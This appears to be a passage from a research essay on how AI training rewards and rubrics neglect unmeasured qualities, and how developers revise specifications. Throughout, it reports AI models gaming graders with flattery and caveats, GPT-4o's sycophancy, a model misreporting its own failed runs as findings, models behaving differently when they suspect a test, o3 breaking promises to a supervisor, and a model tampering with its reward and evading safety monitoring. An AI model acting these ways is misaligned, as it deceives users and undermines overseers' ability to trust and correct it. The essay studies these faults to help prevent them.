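The next round covered newer versions of both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were nearly tied on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

An index can miss such a difference partly because it combines scores for different skills. Lee breaks down the scores of the earlier pair in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. It had set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. An overall lead that comes from mathematics is of little use to an employer whose work involves hardly any of it.

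The models' failures were mostly in judgement. Hong and colleagues found them better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In the later round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

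These qualities would probably suffer if developers trained mainly on tasks with checkable answers. They are probably also the hardest to learn by any method, and Epoch's comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

The 17-point gap may also depend on Epoch's choice of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design, but described it as poor at software engineering.

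The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more to do to make its new models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz's suspicion of gaming is plausible, but it rests on impressions of the finished model. Testing it would require comparing two versions of the model, one trained with AI graders and one without.

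Artificial Analysis's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol shows a more specific trade-off. Its AA-Briefcase test simulates projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. On this test, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on the rubric and on the quality of its analysis, but lower on presentation. Overall it gained about 90 Elo points, which on the usual scale means it would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons between the two.

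On another test, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, equivalent to winning 44 per cent of comparisons with it. It took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for the older model. It also used a third as much text per coding task, which made it cheaper to run than it would otherwise have been. Presentation may have suffered because the model did less work on each task. If so, presentation lost out to economy, a listed item, in competition for a limited budget, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. But this is only a conjecture, because the two models differ in many other ways.

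AI has still improved considerably at work judged by people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI work on real freelance projects with work that a client paid a professional to do. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the share of projects on which the best AI work was at least as good as the professional's rose from 2.5 to 16 per cent in eight months. Part of the rise may come from a better set-up, in which the AI can operate graphical programs and a second AI agent criticises each draft. But professional quality still lags far behind benchmark scores, so it is neglected relative to what benchmarks measure.

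### What training on one skill does to others

Mathematics is a convenient subject for experiments because its answers are easy to check. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first surveyed more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics gained little in other fields. The survey could not establish why, because the models differed in many ways.

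They then ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of a model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for right answers. The reinforcement copy also did well outside mathematics, while the imitation copy often lost general abilities. Since both were trained only on mathematics, the narrow subject was not enough to cause this loss.

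The difference seems to depend on how far each method moves the model from where it started. Imitation trains the model to match someone else's wording throughout a solution. Reinforcement makes it more likely to produce some of the answers it already gives, and Huan and colleagues found that this changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much less than imitation did. This fits the prediction that a model's earlier habits can counteract the effect of the list.

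*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models followed simple instructions attached to maths problems, such as a length limit or a word that the answer had to include. Even the best model followed all of its instructions only about half the time. Training for reasoning, whether by imitation or reinforcement, often made models worse at following instructions, especially when their answers were longer. Repeating the instructions after the model had finished reasoning recovered some of the loss but made its maths less accurate.

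In these models, then, following instructions and solving the problem partly traded off against each other. This does not contradict Huan and colleagues, who tested instruction-following on separate tasks. An instruction about how to write up a proof competes with the proof itself because the model must handle both in one answer, which is not true of an instruction about how to write a letter.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an older study, gives better evidence than these experiments of what happens as the pressure to score well increases. Developers often collect people's ratings of answers, train a "reward model" to predict them, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, whose ratings they treated as the truth, and trained smaller reward models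 to imitate it. They could then track both the score the language model was trained on and the "true" score from the large reward model.

The true score rose at first and then fell, while the score used in training kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they found that the change in the true score was close to

d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. This expression peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The best stopping point is therefore only about 37 per cent of the way to the point where the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more ratings, gave better results.

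This is more gaming than neglect, because the language model exploited errors in the small reward model, which was supposed to measure the same quality as the large one. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory predicts the same course of events for an incomplete list.

Rubrics are meant to reduce this problem by spelling out what a good answer contains. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model with 30 billion parameters on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Training on just over 5,000 examples improved its results on open-ended benchmarks by 5.2 per cent. The model also kept its general and reasoning abilities, although the rubrics did not target them.

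Other qualities did decline when the rubrics left them out. When Huang and colleagues trained only on rubrics for creativity and empathy, the model became worse at obeying strict instructions, and when they trained only on rubrics for obeying instructions, it became less creative. This "seesaw effect", as they called it, is the clearest case here of crowding out under a fixed rubric, because they varied the rubrics and measured what each version left out. They reduced the effect by training on the two kinds of task in separate stages.

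Some answers in the same project also gamed the grader by praising the user's question at the start or themselves at the end, which raised their marks without improving the content. Flattery of users also led OpenAI to withdraw an update to ChatGPT in 2025. A grader can be told to ignore flattery, but to regain the creativity it lost in training on instructions, the model needed examples that rewarded creativity.

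## How AI specifications are revised when neglect is found

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering ChatGPT update is an unusually well documented case of a company finding and correcting neglect in a released model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company had rewarded, what it had failed to test and what it changed. OpenAI published the post within a week of the withdrawal and described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment.

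### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with several reward signals at once. These signals measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written principles, and whether users liked them. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data.

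Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably added to the shift towards flattery, because they sometimes favoured agreeable answers. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

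Adding a new training signal can make flattery more common even if the old signal stays in place. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower on the old signal and 0.4 points higher on the new one, users' ratings. If the ratings have 30 per cent of the total weight, flattery still lowers the combined score by 0.02 points. At 40 per cent, it raises the score by 0.04 points, so training reinforces it.

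Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding and chat, ran safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and gave the model to a small number of users in a trial. The results generally looked good. None of the tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

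The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. If flattery wins approval, it will raise the score in both training and the trial.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

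OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably closer to what the company wants, but it takes longer to measure, and some people may stay satisfied for years with a model that flatters them.

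### Adding a criterion

The most direct repair is to start scoring the neglected quality. This worked for the models that learned to recognise unanswerable maths problems. There is broader evidence in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers 318 training runs and found that changes to the reward accurately predicted the suppression of misbehaviour. The report gives this formula for how fast a reward rises:

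dR/dt = κη·σ

Here σ is how much scores vary across answers to the same question, and κη is a constant for the speed of learning. With κη fitted on a single run, the predicted gains for each part of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

The formula implies that a new criterion will have little effect if the model's answers hardly differ on it. For a pass-or-fail criterion, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that pass. It is 0.5 when half of the answers pass, about 0.1 when one in a hundred does, and zero when none do. Soubki and colleagues point out that training cannot spread a trait that no answer shows. A developer who wants a model to do something it never does must first produce the behavior another way, such as by giving the model examples to imitate.

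The model may also game the new criterion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage honesty during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model kept raising its score by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats. A revision like this can make answers harder to read without making them more honest.

### Updating rubrics during training

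A developer can also add criteria during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) start with a human-written rubric for each question. At each training step, they pair eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. A second language model lists differences between the paired answers that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The researchers remove duplicates and add the remaining criteria, about eight, to the rubric before the model's next adjustment.

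One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The original rubric gives full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds the useful fact that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant remark about acidity. The rubric scores the two answers equally, but comparing them reveals the difference.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, and it improved results by up to 8 per cent over training with fixed rubrics. Some of the tests used human-written rubrics that did not include the criteria added during training, so the model did not improve merely by meeting those criteria.

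The method can only find differences between the answers it compares. If both model versions flatter the user equally, the comparison won't lead to a new criterion. Rezaei and colleagues found that comparing the current model with the version from just before the update worked at least as well overall as comparing it with a much earlier version, although the earlier version should make slow changes easier to see.

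They also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. The difference between the adjustment a rubric produces and the one a complete rubric would produce is at most

K × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where K depends on how sensitive the model's answers are to adjustment. Adding a correct criterion always lowers this limit, but it does not always lower the actual error. Suppose a rubric omits both detail and brevity, each worth 3 points, and every answer has exactly one of the two. The omissions cancel out, because every answer deserves the same 3 extra points. Adding only the criterion for detail halves the limit, yet it creates a bias toward long answers that was not there before.

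### Setting a floor

A floor sets a minimum for one quality while the developer raises the main score as far as possible. Rezaei and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately and balances them with this kind of constrained optimisation.

In the worked example from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when the tasks are substitutes and the bonus is 0.5, requiring effort of at least 0.5 on the omitted task raises effort on it from 0.33 to 0.5. Effort on the listed task falls only from 1.33 to 1.25. But someone has to measure the omitted task to enforce the minimum, and the agent has no reason to exceed it.

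OpenAI's promise to block releases over bad behaviour also sets a minimum standard, applied after training. It can work only if the tests detect the problem. In 2026 Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. The company has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

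### Keeping some measures out of training

Held-out measures, which developers keep out of training and rewards, detect neglect but do not correct it. OpenAI had no such measure of flattery. The closest substitute was the impressions of its expert testers, which did not feed into the reward.

A held-out measure loses much of its value once developers train a model to pass it. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives an example in which a user's preferences conflicted with a grader's. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and did what the user wanted. Such a good result is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

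### Weakening the incentive

Developers can reduce the weight of a harmful reward, stop training earlier, or remove the tasks that teach bad habits. Anthropic took the last approach in February 2026, after noticing Claude Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model, and changed the tasks before continuing. With the same tasks, the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

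By that spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks) for faults such as rewarding cheating or setting impossible tasks. Each had to be fixed and recertified before it could return to training.

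To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other computer systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that faulty rewards can cause serious harm beyond the tasks that contain them, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's clean-up prevented such harm, because the public models differed in other ways too.

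Weakening an incentive also has drawbacks. Restoring the old GPT-4o removed the update's improvements along with its flattery. Reviews, too, depend on the reviewers' judgment. Anthropic found that some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

### Stating reasons and priorities

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its document a "formal framework for model behavior". Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes OpenAI's approach as based more on rules and Anthropic's more on character. Explaining reasons helps because a model might apply them to situations that nobody listed. For example, a model that has learned why flattery is harmful might avoid a form of it that no rubric mentions.

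The GPT-4o case shows the risk of relying on a specification alone. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update, but the reward used in training encouraged it and had the stronger effect. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests of whether models met them.

Training on broad traits is a more promising way to apply such principles. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from fields such as health and education. The training improved behaviour on several other alignment tests.

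In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on an open model with 20 billion parameters, using only 100 training steps. Their model also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. They got much weaker results on other models, perhaps because their artificial training data were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. Both studies rewarded the traits directly, so they do not show that explaining the reasons for a rule works better than adding another rule.

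Behaviour documents are easier to revise than a UN agreement, but they have some of the same inertia. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision nine months after the first version, based on outside feedback and the company's own research. Forethought lists four obstacles to a large change. A company has to rebuild agreement among its lawyers, engineers, leaders and customers. It may have designed its training around the current document, and it gives up wording that it has tested on a vast scale. It may also be proud of its existing approach. These obstacles are a reason to keep detailed tests and rubrics separate from the main document, so that staff can correct them without reopening it.

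### Are more criteria always safer?

The new signal in GPT-4o and the example of detail and brevity show how adding a criterion can make a model worse. Some researchers worry more generally that models trained on many graded tasks will learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake.

They call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026) distinguishes it from gaming in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model in a boat-racing game once gamed its task by spinning in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a model might consider cheating on a coding test, decide that the grader would probably notice, and solve the problem properly. It behaves well in that case, but perhaps only because it expects someone to check.

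Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish reward-seeking from a wish to do what users or developers want. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style preferred by the grader in its own documents, the model gives the grader's preferences more weight than the users'.

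They applied this to versions saved at different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

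| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, while the early version's depended on this only slightly. But the trend varied between tests, and the released o3 also had safety training, which might have changed the result.

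Adding criteria may not remove this tendency. A model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well on each new criterion, so training would not discourage the strategy. A mathematical framework from Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, even favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

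Suppose a developer has 1,000 rounds of training. If they are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, a skill that helps with only one kind gets 100 rounds of practice. With 100 kinds, it gets only 10. In both cases, a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in all 1,000 rounds. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

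In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, but it does show that the effect is not inevitable.

Geodesic, a research group, uses another toy model to argue that the outcome depends on which strategies a model already uses most when reinforcement learning begins, because common strategies get more practice and so become more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* partly supports this, reporting that behaviour before reinforcement learning helped to predict behaviour afterwards, though the training could still change it dramatically.

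Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models will come to seek reward or something similar, especially if developers use "inoculation prompting". With this technique, the training instructions permit the cheating that the reward encourages, so that a model that cheats does not learn to disobey. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises earlier work at Anthropic in which inoculation prompting, preventing the cheating, and varied safety training each reduced the wider harm from cheating.

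That last result, like the work on beneficial traits, is evidence that variety can help when the rewards are sound. The prediction about reward-seeking also concerns the number of different training tasks, not the length of a rubric for one task, so it is a weak reason to leave a known fault out of a rubric. It is a better reason to doubt that a high score on a long list shows a model is safe, since a reward-seeking model could score just as well.

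### A revision procedure

Before training starts, a developer can decide which traits to watch by applying a planned reward to a sample of the model's existing answers and separately rating those answers for unrewarded traits such as flattery, length and expressions of doubt. By Soubki and colleagues' equation, traits that correlate with high rewards are likely to spread. Such a check might have revealed that users' ratings favoured agreeable answers. The developer should then repeat held-out tests at several points in training, as Højmark and colleagues recommend for reward-seeking, because a quality can improve early and decline later. People also need to read some answers without a checklist to look for faults that nobody thought to test for.

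Developers should agree in advance on what will trigger a change to the specification. Otherwise, a team eager to release a model can explain away each bad result. The trigger has to allow for chance. If a model flatters users in 10 per cent of 1,000 test answers, two identical versions could easily differ by 2 or 3 percentage points. A developer who tracks 50 measures and investigates any change that would occur by chance one time in 20 should expect two or three false alarms for each version. Repeating the test on new questions will remove most of them. Similar complaints from several experienced testers should also trigger a change, even if every measure looks good.

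Anyone should be able to report neglect, and the people who report it should be separate from those who can dismiss it. At OpenAI, good test results outweighed the doubts of human testers. At Anthropic, human reviewers overruled correct warnings from automated monitors. Neither people nor software alone should be able to dismiss a warning from the other. Someone not responsible for the release or the training task should investigate each warning and record the reason for any dismissal, and others should recheck a sample of those decisions. Users and outside researchers also need a way to report problems. Supporters of reproductive health had no such procedure under the MDGs, and their target did not come into use until 2008.

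**Developers should stop the harm before they rewrite the specification.** How fast they need to act depends on how many people the model affects and whether the damage is reversible. For agents that can act on other computer systems, even a day may be too slow. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. For a fault like flattery, restoring an earlier version within a day or two is a reasonable standard, so developers need to keep that version ready for use. Finding the cause and changing the reward may take weeks. Behaviour documents can change more slowly, but an urgent correction should not wait for the next scheduled review.

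Developers should check whether a repair has moved the neglect somewhere else. They can train two copies from the same saved version, one with the repair and one without, and compare them on the neglected quality and on measures not used to design the repair. The qualities most likely to suffer are those that compete with the repaired one for space or time. If the repair adds a reward for honesty, for example, testers should check whether answers have become longer, vaguer or full of caveats. If a release combines several repairs, developers should also test them together, because the changes to GPT-4o had each looked harmless alone.

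For serious faults, the developer can also repeat Højmark and colleagues' test on the repaired model. If the model stops being honest when it believes that the grader rewards something else, the repair has taught it little more than what the grader rewards. Any held-out test that has guided the repair should count as part of training, and the developer needs a new one to replace it.
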